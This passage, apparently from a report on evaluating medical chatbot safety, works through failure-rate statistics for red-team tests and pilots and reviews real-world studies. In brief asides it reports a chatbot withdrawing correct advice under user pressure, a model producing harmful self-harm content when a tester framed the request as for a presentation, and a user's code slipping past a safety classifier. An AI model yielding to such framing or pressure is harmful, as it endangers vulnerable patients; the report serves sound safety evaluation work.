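Failure rates usually count failing to mention a leaflet the same as telling a dying patient to go to bed. Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025), in *First, do NOHARM*, instead graded the possible harm of individual recommendations. Their benchmark tests clinical consultations rather than chats with patients. It contains 100 cases based on questions that primary care doctors at Stanford sent to specialists, along with 1,000 variants.

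The researchers listed 4,249 things a doctor might do in these cases, such as ordering a test or starting a drug. Three physicians rated each one from 1 to 9. A 9 meant that omitting the action could cause severe harm, and a 1 meant that recommending it could. Ratings closer to the middle meant moderate or mild harm, or no clear answer. An error counted as severe only if all three physicians rated it severe.

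Depending on the model, 2.9% to 24.6% of cases had a potentially severe error. More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions, such as not recommending a critical test. The researchers calculated that recommending nothing could cause severe harm in 37% of cases, so even the worst model was better than no advice.

Giving no advice would be a severe error in 37% of the cases, so this figure also shows how dangerous the set is. If all severe errors were omissions, the worst model would have made one in about two-thirds of those cases (24.6 ÷ 37) and the best in about 8%. A hospital could calculate the same figure for its own red-team set by asking clinicians what would happen to each patient who got no advice.

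Comparing a patient-facing chatbot with "do nothing" favors the chatbot, because most patients would otherwise ask someone else. Omissions may also matter more when the user is a patient rather than a doctor. The scoring was strict and often counted an action as missing if the model only implied it. A doctor can fill in an implied step, but a patient who isn't told to have her ketones checked probably won't think of it.

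ISO 14971, the international standard for managing the risks of medical devices, defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. DCB0129, England's standard for makers of health software, follows the same approach. Manufacturers often place each hazard on a grid of probability and severity, like the illustrative one below.

| Severity of the harm | Rare | Occasional | Frequent |
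|---|---|---|---|
| Death or permanent injury | Reduce the risk | Unacceptable | Unacceptable |
| Temporary injury | Acceptable | Reduce the risk | Unacceptable |
| Inconvenience | Acceptable | Acceptable | Reduce the risk |

ISO 14971 doesn't say where the boundaries lie. The manufacturer has to set and justify them, ideally before it knows the test results.

The likelihood in a risk matrix is the chance that a patient is harmed, so a red-team failure rate can't be used there directly. For a chatbot, that chance depends on how often the scenario comes up, how often the chatbot fails in it, and how often a failure leads to harm. Suppose ketoacidosis comes up in one conversation in 10,000, the chatbot fails in 20% of those, and a third of the failures harm the patient. About seven patients would then be harmed per million conversations. That may count as "rare" despite the 20% failure rate,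 but the harm is severe enough that the risk is still not "acceptable".

### From the test to everyday use

Failures are easier to estimate than harms, because nobody has to guess how many patients will ignore bad advice or have a sister who is a nurse. If testers report a failure rate for each type of scenario, a hospital can reweight the rates to match its own patients:

overall failure rate = sum over all scenario types of (exposure share × failure rate)

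If high-risk cases make up 1% of conversations, Hartford's 8.5% failure rate in those cases means 85 failures per 100,000 conversations (0.01 × 0.085). If they make up 5%, it means 425. In the 1% example, a failure rate of 0.1% in the other 99% of conversations would add 99 failures per 100,000, although most of those would probably be less severe. It is therefore better to add up failures separately for each level of severity than to merge them into one total.

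The calculation also assumes that the high-risk cases in the test resemble those in real use. Suppose half of a test set consists of textbook emergencies, in which the chatbot fails 1% of the time, and half of subtle ones, in which it fails 16% of the time. Its average failure rate on the test is 8.5%. Suppose also that 1% of real conversations are high-risk. If four-fifths of those are textbook emergencies, the chatbot fails in 40 conversations per 100,000, but if four-fifths are subtle, it fails in 130. Dividing the scenarios into narrower types reduces this problem but leaves fewer scenarios of each type, which makes every rate less certain.

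The exposure shares are the hardest part to obtain before launch. Hospitals can start from telephone triage records, as Seidel and colleagues did in Germany, and correct the shares once their own patients begin to write. Clinicians should sort the messages by the patient's final diagnosis where it is known. If the chatbot sorts them, it will count any case of ketoacidosis it mistakes for a stomach bug as a stomach bug, and the exposure share of ketoacidosis will look too small.

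Outsiders can do this calculation only if a red-team report discloses:

- what "high-risk" means, with grave outcomes, hard-to-recognise cases and adversarial conversations marked separately;
- the types of scenario, with a definition clear enough for someone else to sort real conversations into them;
- the number of different scenarios, conversations and failures for each type;
- the severity of each scenario, who graded it, and whether they did so before seeing the chatbot's answers;
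- under-triage and over-triage as separate counts;
- whether the chatbot could ask questions and answer freely;
- the estimated exposure share of each type and the source of the estimate.

The Mount Sinai team published its vignettes, labels and responses, so others could see that asthma cases accounted for most of the errors and challenge how they were labelled. Hartford's study has no definition of "high-risk", so readers can't tell whether the 8.5% applies to one conversation in 20 or one in 1,000.

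## How many pilot conversations it takes to see a rare failure

The more often an unsafe chatbot would complete a pilot without failures, the less such a result shows that a hospital's chatbot is safe. A hospital may still take it as proof, because a pilot has the realistic mix of conversations that a red-team set lacks.

### From a clean pilot to an upper bound

The arithmetic is the same as for repeated red-team attempts. If a chatbot fails in a fraction p of independent conversations, the chance that n of them all go well is

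(1 − p)ⁿ

If PatientGPT failed once in every 1,000 conversations, the chance of no failures in a pilot of 400 would be 0.999⁴⁰⁰, or 67%. If it failed once in every 100, the chance would be 1.8%. A pilot of this size with no failures is therefore good evidence against a failure rate of 1% but very weak evidence against a rate of 0.1%.

The upper bound is the failure rate at which a clean result would have only a 5% chance. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives

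upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For 400 conversations this is 0.746%. Any higher rate would produce at least one failure in more than 95% of such pilots.

The rule of three is a shortcut to nearly the same number. Taking logarithms of (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives n × ln(1 − p) = −2.996. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so p is about 3/n. For 400 conversations, p is about 0.75%, or 750 failures per 100,000 conversations. This is the highest failure rate consistent, at 95% confidence, with seeing no failures in 400 conversations, and the true rate could be far lower or even zero.

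The rule comes from medicine. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, trace it to a 1981 paper by Louis and a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand, "If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?" They revisit the 1983 paper's example of a new contrast agent, a substance that makes tissues easier to see on a scan. The old agent causes a serious reaction in about 15 of every 10,000 patients, and none of the first 167 patients given the new one has a reaction. The rule puts the upper bound at 1.8%, which is 12 times the old agent's known risk. The bound would fall to that risk only after 2,000 patients without a reaction.

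In the 1990s, some surgeons claimed to have had no deaths or even no complications in their series of keyhole operations. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) gave them the same reminder in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, telling them to keep 3/n in mind as the maximum risk.

Eypasch and colleagues give the rule of three for samples of more than 30 patients because it is inaccurate in very small ones. For ten conversations with no failures, it puts the upper limit on the failure rate at 30%, while the exact formula gives 26%. For two, it gives an impossible 150%.

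The bound is also one-sided, whereas the earlier intervals for red-team failure rates are two-sided. A two-sided 95% interval allows only a 2.5% chance of error at its upper end, so for 400 conversations with no failures its upper limit is 0.92%. Either convention is acceptable, but a company that switches between them can make one pilot look better than another.

The same formula, solved for n, gives the size of pilot that has a 95% chance of showing at least one failure:

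| True failure rate | Conversations needed for a 95% chance of at least one failure | Chance that 400 conversations show at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 20 | 59 | almost 100% |
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 98% |
| 1 in 200 | 598 | 87% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 33% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 4% |

Kaur gets the same sizes for safety tests of AI models in general. A failure ten times rarer takes about ten times as many conversations to find. *Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs* (2025) mentions one in a million as a possible rate of unsafe outputs in a well-behaved model. A pilot would need about three million conversations to find failures that rare.

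A larger pilot is also more likely to include a failure. Suppose a hospital will tolerate at most one failure in 1,000 conversations and therefore requires a pilot of 2,995 conversations with no failures. It would still reject a chatbot that fails once in 10,000 conversations, a tenth of the limit, 26% of the time. If the hospital allowed one failure in the pilot, it would need about 4,740 conversations to establish the same limit, but it would reject this chatbot only about 8% of the time.

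### The conversations in which a failure could occur

The 0.75% bound is based on all the conversations in the pilot, including many in which a dangerous mistake was hardly possible. A question about whether to fast before a blood test counts toward the total, but it doesn't test how the chatbot handles chest pain.

According to Palmer, a third of the conversations in Hartford's early testing concerned the patient's own symptoms. If the pilot had the same share, the upper bound for those 133 conversations is 2.2%, three times the overall figure. Emergencies are rarer. If they made up 1% of the pilot, there were four, and if the chatbot handled all four without a failure, the upper bound is 53%. If there were none, the pilot provides no direct evidence about emergencies.

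The share of questions about symptoms differs a great deal between services, so one hospital can't assume that another's share applies to its own chatbot. In *How people use Copilot for Health*, Costa-Gomes, Tolmachev and colleagues (2026) analysed more than 500,000 health conversations with Microsoft's general chatbot. According to TechTarget, only 10.9% concerned symptoms or health worries that users explicitly said they had. But in *Directional AI Advice* (2026), a study of a patient chatbot's logs from 956 visits, two-thirds of the messages were about symptoms. If a pilot of 400 conversations had no failures, the upper bound on the failure rate for symptom questions would be 6.6% with Copilot's share and 1.1% with a share of two-thirds.

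In 81.5% of the conversations in those logs, the patient sent a single message and received a single reply. If a pilot of 400 conversations followed the same pattern, only 74 would go any further. Some failures, such as withdrawing correct advice when the patient objects, need a longer exchange, and the bound for those would be 4%.

If a single rare condition such as ketoacidosis comes up in one conversation in 10,000, as in the earlier illustration, a pilot of 400 conversations has a 96% chance of including no patient with it. If the chatbot fails in a fifth of these cases, it fails one such patient in every 50,000 conversations on average. A hospital would need about 150,000 conversations for a 95% chance of seeing at least one such failure.

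A published upper bound on a failure rate can obscure how small the denominator is. In *Beyond Simulations*, Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2026) studied Ash, a mental health chatbot from Slingshot AI, which employs most of the researchers. Clinicians reviewed 600 conversations drawn at random from 20,000, without seeing the automated flags. Every user who showed signs of suicidal thoughts or self-harm had received crisis resources, so the researchers used the rule of three (3/600) to put the upper bound on the failure rate at 0.50%.

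However, only six of the 600 conversations contained such signs, and no failures in six gives an upper bound of 39%. At most 0.50% of all conversations involve a user at risk who gets no crisis resources, but what matters to a user at risk is their own chance of getting none, which could be as high as 39%.

In the researchers' larger audit of the same 20,000 conversations, clinicians reviewed those that an AI judge had flagged and Ash's own safety classifier had missed. They found three users who had disclosed self-harm and received no crisis resources. A random sample of 600 would miss all three 91% of the time, so the clean sample was the likely result despite these failures. Stamatis and colleagues acknowledge that some serious misses may be too rare for their sample to detect.

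### A clean pilot and an 8.5% red-team rate

Hartford found failures in 8.5% of high-risk scenarios but no apparent safety issues in 400 real conversations, possibly because high-risk conversations are rare. If they make up 1% of use, a pilot of 400 contains about four. At a failure rate of 8.5%, the expected number of failures is 400 × 0.01 × 0.085, or 0.34, and the chance of seeing none is (1 − 0.00085)⁴⁰⁰, or 71%.

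The exposure shares in this table are illustrative because Hartford has not published the actual share. The last column shows how often a chatbot ten times safer in high-risk conversations would complete the same pilot without a failure.

| High-risk share of conversations | High-risk conversations in 400 | Expected failures at 8.5% | Chance of no failures at 8.5% | Chance of no failures at 0.85% |
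|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4 | 0.34 | 71% | 97% |
| 5% | 20 | 1.7 | 18% | 84% |
| 10% | 40 | 3.4 | 3% | 71% |

Ran Shaul may well be right that PatientGPT passed the test, but at an exposure share of 1%, a chatbot that mishandles one high-risk patient in twelve would usually have passed too. At that share, the clean pilot shifts the odds towards the safer chatbot by a factor of only 1.4 (97% divided by 71%). At 5%, the factor is 4.6, which is reasonable evidence. Nobody outside Hartford can tell which share is closer to the truth.

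The pilot would clearly conflict with the red-team result only if more than about 9% of its conversations were high-risk. To have a 95% chance of seeing a failure if the 8.5% rate holds, a pilot would need about 700 conversations if 5% were high-risk and about 3,500 if 1% were.

This calculation assumes that the pilot's clinicians counted the same kinds of errors as the red team. If the red team counted every invented detail about a patient and the clinicians noted only dangerous advice, a pilot with no recorded errors is even less surprising.

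### Missed failures, repeat users and changing software

A clean pilot means only that the reviewers noticed no failures. If they notice 70% of failures, the 0.75% bound covers only failures they would notice, and the bound on all failures is 0.746% divided by 0.7, or about 1.07%. This is the same correction used earlier for an AI judge's errors, with a false alarm rate close to zero because clinicians recheck every flag.

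The 70% is an illustration, but there is good reason to doubt that reviewers catch every failure. In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026), two clinicians rated whether 50 AI answers handled uncertainty appropriately, and agreed on 74% of them (kappa 0.47). All four AI judges were more lenient than the stricter clinician. A disagreement does not always mean that someone missed a failure, but if an answer is dangerous and only one clinician flags it, the other has missed it.

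If two reviewers each catch 70% of failures independently, together they catch 91%, and the bound falls to 0.82%. In practice, they will tend to miss the same failures. If the young woman with ketoacidosis never mentions her diabetes and the reviewers can't see her record, both will think advice about a stomach bug looks fine.

Hospitals seldom know the detection rate precisely. The AI judge in the Ash study flagged all six conversations in which clinicians had found a risk, but with so few cases its true detection rate could be as low as 54%. Dividing by 0.54 instead of 0.7 raises the bound for 400 conversations to 1.4%. This calculation combines two worst cases, and *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that such combinations are more pessimistic than the 5% level suggests. Showing the bound for several plausible detection rates is more informative.

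Repeat users also weaken the bound, because a patient who returns four times may ask about the same knee each time, and the chatbot reads the same record with the same mistakes in it. Suppose the 400 conversations came from 100 patients with four each, and the correlation between one patient's conversations was 0.3. The correction described earlier for repeated scenarios divides 400 by 1.9, which gives the equivalent of about 211 independent conversations and a bound of 1.4%. If reviewers also caught only 70% of failures, the bound would be 2.0%.

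Because this correction is approximate, Kaur recommends also reporting the exact bound for the actual number of conversations. A hospital that doesn't know the correlation can count patients instead. If none of 100 patients experiences a failure, at most about 3% of patients would experience one over a similar number of conversations.

None of these corrections helps with patients the pilot left out. Suppose a pilot excludes pregnant women and people with mental health complaints, and they later make up 5% of users. With no other evidence about them, the upper bound on the overall failure rate is 0.95 × 0.746% + 5%, or about 5.7%, because the pilot can't rule out failure in all of their conversations. The actual rate is probably lower, but the reason to think so has to come from outside the pilot.

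Volunteers may also differ from later users in less obvious ways. If high-risk conversations make up 0.5% of a pilot among healthy, confident portal users and 2% after the full launch, failures in such conversations will be four times as common as expected from the pilot, even if the chatbot is unchanged.

The Boston trial of AMIE had no safety stops in 100 conversations, which puts an upper bound of about 3% on the rate of such stops. But the patients knew that a physician was observing them, and Brodeur and colleagues say that some of the system's good performance may be due to the Hawthorne effect, a change in behaviour that comes from being observed. Patients may describe their symptoms more carefully when they know a doctor is reading.

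Developers often change a chatbot during its pilot. If they replace the language model after 250 conversations, only the remaining 150 test the version that patients will get, and the bound rises to 2.0%. The count should start again after a new language model or new triage instructions, because either can change the answer to almost any symptom. Correcting a clinic's opening hours doesn't justify discarding the earlier conversations.

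If Hartford's clinicians scored only 200 of the pilot's conversations against set criteria, a possibility raised earlier, the bound from those is 1.5%.

### When the pilot does find a failure

A pilot that finds failures can still put an upper bound on the failure rate. The Clopper–Pearson method, which *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) applies to language models, works for any number of failures. Its upper bound is the failure rate at which a pilot would have only a 5% chance of seeing that few failures or fewer. In 400 conversations, the bound is about 1.2% for one failure, 1.6% for two and 1.9% for three. The rule of three, which divides 3 by the number of conversations when there are no failures, still roughly works if the 3 is replaced by 4.7, 6.3 or 7.8 for one, two or three failures. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* counts the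 loss of simplicity once a failure occurs as one of the rule's main shortcomings.

The textbook interval is as unreliable here as it was for small red-team sets. For one failure in 400 conversations, its upper end is 0.74%, slightly lower than the exact upper bound for no failures in the same number. According to *Safety evaluation and confidence intervals* (1997), clinical studies that find no adverse events often report no confidence interval.

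A single failure also gives only a rough idea of how common failures are. The two-sided exact interval for one failure in 400 conversations runs from 0.006% to 1.4%, so the chatbot might fail anywhere from once in 16,000 conversations to once in 72. The transcript is more useful than the rate because the hospital can base new tests on it. If the chatbot missed a case of ketoacidosis, the hospital should write a dozen similar cases and run each many times. Within a day, the results would show whether the chatbot usually makes this mistake or the patient was unlucky.

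Repairing the chatbot and starting a new pilot is reasonable, but the hospital has to report the old pilot as well. A chatbot that fails in 0.75% of conversations has a 5% chance of getting through 400 without a failure. If the repairs achieve nothing and the hospital runs up to five pilots, the chance that at least one has no failures rises to 23%.

### Inviting patients at higher risk

A hospital can learn more from the same number of conversations by recruiting people who are likely to need urgent advice, such as patients who use insulin, take blood thinners or have recently had surgery. If this raised the high-risk share from 1% to 10%, a pilot of 400 conversations would include 40 high-risk ones instead of four. If none of those failed, the upper bound on the high-risk failure rate would be 7.2% instead of 53%. If the true rate were 8.5%, the pilot would have a 97% chance of including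 at least one high-risk failure. Lowering the bound to 1% would take 299 high-risk conversations without a failure, which means about 3,000 conversations in a pilot that recruited this way or 30,000 in an ordinary one.

*Judge-dependent safety gains and model-specific helpfulness costs of evidence-sufficiency prompting* (2026) used enrichment to measure how many unsafe answers an AI judge catches. The researchers picked 72 responses to cases with missing information and to prompts that pushed the model to commit itself. They selected responses by case and prompt because selecting them by the judge's verdicts would have biased the result. Clinicians found 9.1% of these unsafe, compared with roughly 2% to 7% in earlier sets. Even with enrichment, the estimate of the judge's detection rate rested on only six to eight unsafe answers.

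An enriched pilot is open to the ethical objection that it gives an unproven chatbot to the people it could hurt most. Close supervision partly addresses this, especially if a clinician approves the advice before the patient sees it, but a pilot with that approval step doesn't show what patients do when the chatbot advises them directly. The red team should also test the same conditions thoroughly before the pilot, to find any that the chatbot mishandles before patients use it.

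Another medical objection is that a hospital can only invite patients whose risk it already knows about, and ketoacidosis is sometimes the first sign that a person has diabetes. Someone without a diagnosis would never be invited, and their ketoacidosis is harder for the chatbot to recognise because their record doesn't mention insulin. Patients who have lived with diabetes for years may also describe their symptoms better. The enriched pilot's overall failure rate needs reweighting before it applies to ordinary users, but reweighting can't correct for the absence of undiagnosed patients from the sample.

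### Using earlier evidence

The rule of three does not use anything known before the pilot. Bayesian statistics starts with a prior, a distribution describing which failure rates seem plausible in advance, and updates it with the new data. A common choice is the beta distribution, with parameters *a* and *b*. Winkler and colleagues interpret this prior as equivalent to having already seen *a* + *b* cases, of which *a* had bad outcomes. After *r* bad outcomes in *n* new cases, the parameters become *a* + *r* and *b* + *n* − *r*, and the mean of the updated distribution for the failure rate is (*a* + *r*) / (*a* + *b* + *n*).

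In the contrast agent example, it would be reasonable to expect the new agent to be roughly as safe as the old one. Winkler and colleagues choose a prior with an average risk of 0.15% and a 95% chance that the risk is below 0.75%. This prior carries only as much weight as data showing 0.042 reactions in 28 patients. After 167 patients without a reaction, the average risk falls to 0.022%, with a 95% chance that the risk is below 0.11%. The rule of three had given an upper limit of 1.8%.

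Most of that improvement comes from the prior, which is also the main objection to the method. A neutral prior doesn't avoid this problem when there are no failures. Winkler and colleagues compare several priors that statisticians regard as uninformative and find that, after ten clean cases, the 95% limit ranges from almost zero to 23.8%, depending on the prior.

For a chatbot, the natural prior is the red-team result. Suppose the red team found 17 failures in 200 high-risk scenarios, and the pilot then included four high-risk conversations without a failure. The estimated failure rate barely changes, from 8.5% to 8.3% (17/204). But a red team picks hard cases, so a hospital might give each scenario only a tenth of the weight of a real conversation. The prior is then 1.7 failures in 20, and the four conversations lower the estimate to 7.1%. With 20 high-risk conversations and no failures,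 the estimate is 7.7% with scenarios at full weight and 4.3% at one-tenth weight.

The pilot data can't settle how much weight a red-team scenario should get, and a company that wants to launch has a motive to give it very little. A hospital should therefore set the weight before the pilot starts and publish the result for several values. That still seems better to me than quoting the pilot's 0.75% alone, which ignores the red-team study.

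Earlier pilots of the same chatbot also provide evidence. If seven hospitals each ran 400 conversations without a failure, the pooled bound would be 0.11%. Pooling requires the same version of the chatbot, the same definition of failure and broadly similar patients. It also requires every hospital to report its results, even if its pilot went badly. Pooling is less informative about errors that depend on local clinics and their opening hours.

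Winkler and colleagues also object that using a cautious upper bound can lead to underestimating a risk. Smith's newborn daughter was the first baby to test positive for a rare metabolic disorder in an experimental screening programme, after about 13,000 correct negatives. Using the rule of three's upper bound as the false alarm rate gave her a 1.8% chance of having the disorder, compared with 5.3% using a prior based on expert advice. Assuming a high false alarm rate as a precaution had understated her risk.

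A hospital could make the same mistake with an AI judge. Suppose the chatbot fails once in 1,000 conversations and the judge catches every failure. If staff cautiously assume that the judge wrongly flags 1% of safe conversations, they will expect only about 9% of its flags to be real failures. If the judge actually wrongly flags 0.1% of safe conversations, about half of its flags are real failures. Staff who expect mostly false alarms may read the flagged conversations less carefully.

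### What a small pilot is good at

Small pilots are good at finding common problems. *A simple formula for the calculation of sample size in pilot studies* (2015), written for clinical research, calculates that 59 participants are enough to find, with 95% confidence, a problem that affects 5% of participants. The first 59 users of a hospital chatbot might reveal that it misreads a common laboratory unit, that patients can't find the button for booking a visit, or that they give up when the questions become brusque. Some of these problems affect safety, since a patient who gives up halfway through never gets the advice to go to hospital.

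A pilot of 400 conversations can also measure frequent errors fairly well. If the chatbot unnecessarily sends 10% of patients with minor symptoms to urgent care, a pilot with 133 conversations about symptoms should contain around a dozen examples. Clinicians can compare these to see whether the chatbot overreacts to one word or is too cautious in general.

Although nobody observed a high-risk failure in the pilot, its most valuable result may be its count of what patients ask about. If 133 of 400 conversations concern symptoms, the 95% interval for that share is about 29% to 38%. If four are high-risk, the interval is roughly 0.3% to 2.5%. That interval is wide, but a hospital that previously had to guess the share of high-risk conversations can now multiply a measured share by a red-team failure rate. A failure rate of 8.5% would give between about 23 and 216 high-risk failures per 100,000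 conversations.

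## What tests with real people have found

People can reach the wrong answer using a chatbot that is capable of giving the right one. In a randomised trial led by the University of Oxford and published in February 2026, nearly 1,300 online volunteers each had to decide what was wrong with the patient in a medical scenario and what that patient should do. Doctors wrote the scenarios, which included a young man with a severe headache after a night out and a new mother who was constantly out of breath. Some volunteers consulted a chatbot, while the others used any other method they liked, usually a search engine.

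### Describing symptoms to a chatbot

The researchers first gave the scenarios directly to the three models in the trial, GPT-4o, Command R+ and Llama 3. According to Science News' *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots*, the models identified the condition 95% of the time and recommended the right action, such as calling a doctor or going to urgent care, a little over 56% of the time. When volunteers used the same models for the same cases, fewer than 35% identified the condition and about 44% chose the right action. People who used search tools such as Google did better at identifying the condition, with more than 40% getting it right.

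The figures on choosing the right action matter more for safety than the drop from 95% to 35% in naming the illness, which made the headlines. A patient who needs hospital care is safer going without knowing what is wrong than naming the illness correctly and staying at home. The right action was chosen about 12 percentage points less often when a person was involved. The models on their own still chose the wrong action in more than 40% of cases, so they were much better at naming an illness than at judging its urgency. ChatGPT Health showed the same weakness when it named ketoacidosis and then recommended waiting.

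The University of Oxford's *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* lists three causes of the gap. Volunteers often didn't know what to tell the chatbot, small differences in wording changed its answers greatly, and its replies mixed good and bad advice that volunteers couldn't tell apart. Adam Mahdi, the senior researcher, told Science News that people tend to give information slowly instead of all at once.

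Two volunteers had the same scenario, a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a type of stroke in which blood bleeds into the space around the brain. Both told GPT-4o about a headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. One said they had "suddenly developed the worst headache ever", and GPT-4o correctly told them to get medical help immediately. The other called it a "terrible headache", and GPT-4o suggested it was a migraine and advised rest in a dark, quiet room. Following that advice could have killed a real patient.

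The second volunteer didn't mention that the pain came on suddenly, and the chatbot didn't ask, as a doctor would have. Draelos and colleagues found that failing to ask for missing information was the most common fault in chatbots of the same period.

Some volunteers ignored the chatbot even when it was right. Under this report's definition, that isn't a failure, because the output met the safety criterion, but it can harm a patient just as much. It also compounds the problem of people describing their symptoms poorly. If, for example, people describe their symptoms well enough for the chatbot to name the right condition in 70% of conversations, and half of those people believe it, only 35% of all users end up with the right answer, but a red team that reads only the chatbot's replies would record 70%.

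The three models were among the best available in late 2024 but are now about two years old, so these percentages can't be assumed to hold for a chatbot released in 2026. Mahdi thought that more medical knowledge would hardly have helped, because the models already had it. Asking users better questions might help. PatientGPT's intake mode and its access to medical records should reduce the harm from incomplete descriptions, but they won't help when users ignore the advice.

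The volunteers were also acting as patients. Someone who has only read about a headache may describe it less vividly than someone who has one, and may care less about the answer. But the volunteers had a doctor's tidy summary in front of them, which real patients don't.

### Patients with a physician watching

In the AMIE trial in Boston, real patients used a chatbot designed to take a history by asking questions, summarise it for the patient to correct, and only then present possible diagnoses. For 88 of the 98 patients who went on to see their clinician, the chatbot's list included the diagnosis that physicians later established from the medical records. This suggests that ordinary patients can supply the necessary facts when a chatbot asks for them. The result can't be compared directly with the Oxford result, which measured what users concluded rather than what the chatbot listed.

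Brodeur and colleagues paused recruitment after the first ten patients while the hospital's staff read every transcript. They found no reason to change the protocol and continued to 100 conversations. Adam Rodman, who commented on PatientGPT in Palmer's article, helped lead the study and was a visiting researcher at Google for part of it.

The supervising physicians never had to stop a conversation, which puts the upper bound on the rate of such stops at about 3% if AMIE is treated as a single system. But after 50 conversations, the researchers switched the underlying model from Gemini 2.5 Pro to the faster Gemini 2.5 Flash because replies had become too slow. Each version had about 50 conversations without a stop, so the upper bound for either one alone is 5.8%.

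No stop is also a much weaker result than no failure. Because the physicians spoke to each patient immediately afterwards, they could let a smaller error pass and correct it then. In the version of the study released in March 2026, physicians made remarks to three patients:

- One physician asked further questions to rule out a possible emergency, which the patient turned out not to have.
- Another explained when the patient should seek emergency care.
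- A third corrected AMIE's statement that the patient's surgery lay in the future, when it had already taken place.

The first two remarks concern the kind of advice an unsupervised chatbot has to get right. If AMIE had left a possible emergency unresolved, a strict reviewer would call that a failure, even though the patient was fine. Counting all three as failures gives an upper bound of 7.6%.

*The Lancet* published the study in October 2026, and press reports of that version give higher numbers. Hits Radio's *Study says AI chatbots could safely help diagnose patients before GPs* mentions one hallucination and five conversations in which clinical information was added. Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026) reports that physicians corrected or added to as many as six conversations in total. Neither report explains the increase. Six in 98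 gives an upper bound of about 12%, four times the bound for stops in essentially the same conversations.

A doctor also rated one conversation "somewhat harmful" because AMIE had made the patient anxious by listing cancer as a possible diagnosis. Severe distress was one of the criteria for stopping, so the anxiety either was not that severe or became apparent only later.

Brodeur and colleagues point out that being observed may also have made patients less likely to argue with the chatbot by citing something from the internet. The WhatsApp chatbots tested by Mittal and colleagues withdrew correct advice under that kind of pressure. AMIE's result is therefore weak evidence of how well it holds its position. The researchers say in the *Lancet* version that their evidence "does not yet support autonomous use for diagnosis, triage, or management".

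### A company that read every clinical conversation

Included Health, an American company that provides virtual care and helps people navigate the health system, ran a much larger pilot. From June to August 2025, it offered its chatbot, built on GPT-4, to half of its patients. Doctors, nurses and a pharmacist read all the clinical conversations each day for seven weeks. Included Health published a paper on the pilot in *NEJM Catalyst*, and the figures here come from the company's own summary.

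Included Health's *A peer-reviewed blueprint for safe, AI-led clinical guidance* reports that 96% of the reviewed responses were clinically accurate and that none left a safety risk unaddressed. A classifier sorted patients' questions into standard, high-risk and emergency, and sent them to the chatbot or to staff accordingly. The classifier handled 80% of the questions appropriately. A main aim was to send fewer standard questions straight to a person, and the number fell by 65% compared with the previous arrangement.

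According to the summary, the chatbot still gave accurate guidance and directed patients to appropriate care in "the 1.7% of high-risk cases where the guardrail was not triggered". This most naturally means that the guardrail missed 1.7% of the high-risk cases, but it could also mean that such misses made up 1.7% of all questions. In that case, if a tenth of all questions were high-risk, the guardrail would have missed 17% of the high-risk ones.

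Even on the natural reading, the percentage is hard to interpret without a denominator. Neither Included Health's (2026) announcement of the paper nor the summary gives the number of conversations the clinicians read. One miss in 58 high-risk cases and ten in 588 both round to 1.7%, but the upper bound on the miss rate is about 8% for the first and 2.9% for the second.

The pilot still has an advantage over AMIE's because patients used the chatbot as part of an ordinary service, with nobody watching the screen, but clinicians read every clinical exchange within a day. A hospital with enough staff could do the same.

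### Random samples from chatbots in use

When there are too many conversations for clinicians to read, researchers have to choose which ones they see. Stamatis and colleagues drew 10,000 conversations with the mental health chatbot Ash from September 2025 and another 10,000 from December. All had at least three messages and came from users who had agreed to share their data for research. An AI judge checked each conversation four times for signs of suicidal thoughts or self-harm.

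Ash's chatbot can give the user a crisis line, and a separate classifier can display a banner with one. The researchers counted an end-to-end failure only if a user at risk got no crisis resources from either safeguard. This is sensible, since a user who sees the banner has the number, whatever the chatbot wrote.

The judge flagged 800 conversations. The classifier had already caught 456 of them, and clinicians read the other 344 and found real signs of risk in 80. The chatbot itself had offered crisis resources in 77 of these. The other three were the failures mentioned earlier, which all involved self-harm and were from September.

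Stamatis and colleagues report this as a failure rate of 0.38%, or three in 800. But the 800 include 264 conversations in which the clinicians found no risk, so no failure was possible. Without those, the rate is three in 536, or 0.56%, assuming that the classifier was right about all 456 of its own detections. Among the 80 users whom the classifier missed and clinicians confirmed to be at risk, the rate is 3.75%, which is how often the second safeguard fails when the first one has failed.

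Clinicians read all 600 randomly sampled conversations, whether or not the judge had flagged them, so they could catch risks the judge missed. However, only six of these conversations showed signs of risk.

Simulated tests of the same chatbot, Ash, had given results ranging from near-perfect safety to one failure in ten, which made its behaviour with real users hard to predict. On prompts about self-harm, eating disorders and drugs, Ash produced potentially harmful content in 6.2% of responses, compared with 18% to 52% for six general models. Its rate for the self-harm prompts alone was 0.4%, but this rose to 10% when the tester added that the answer was for a presentation. On two other test sets, Ash and all the general models scored close to 100% for safety.

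Unlike the audit, these tests measured whether the model would supply dangerous information on request. They ran Ash without its classifier or banner. Real users also wrote things that a tester would be unlikely to invent. One had developed a private code in which shapes stood for self-harm and colours for the level of danger. When the user later wrote only in code, the classifier didn't trigger, but the chatbot interpreted the code correctly and offered crisis resources.

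### Errors in conversations that looked fine

The Parkinson's chatbot jAImes gives the clearest evidence of what automated review can miss. A German patient foundation opened it to the public in November 2025. It answers from a library of 221 selected documents and has instructions not to diagnose or adjust treatment. In *Real-world use and evaluation of a generative AI chatbot for Parkinson's disease*, Lange, Mardi and colleagues (2026) evaluated all 2,035 conversations from the chatbot's first 129 days. Their team included the chatbot's developer and the foundation's president, but two neurologists with no ties to either decided which errors were critical.

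An AI judge rated 88.6% of the conversations as good. It flagged 212, and negative or mixed user feedback brought the total for review to 224. The neurologists examined the 45 most worrying and confirmed five critical events. One was a wrong statement about a clinical trial, and another was an apparent attempt to manipulate the chatbot. In the other three, users expressed suicidal thoughts. The chatbot gave two of these users emergency contacts but did not fully follow the protocol. It gave no emergency contacts to the third, who had recently learned of their diagnosis.

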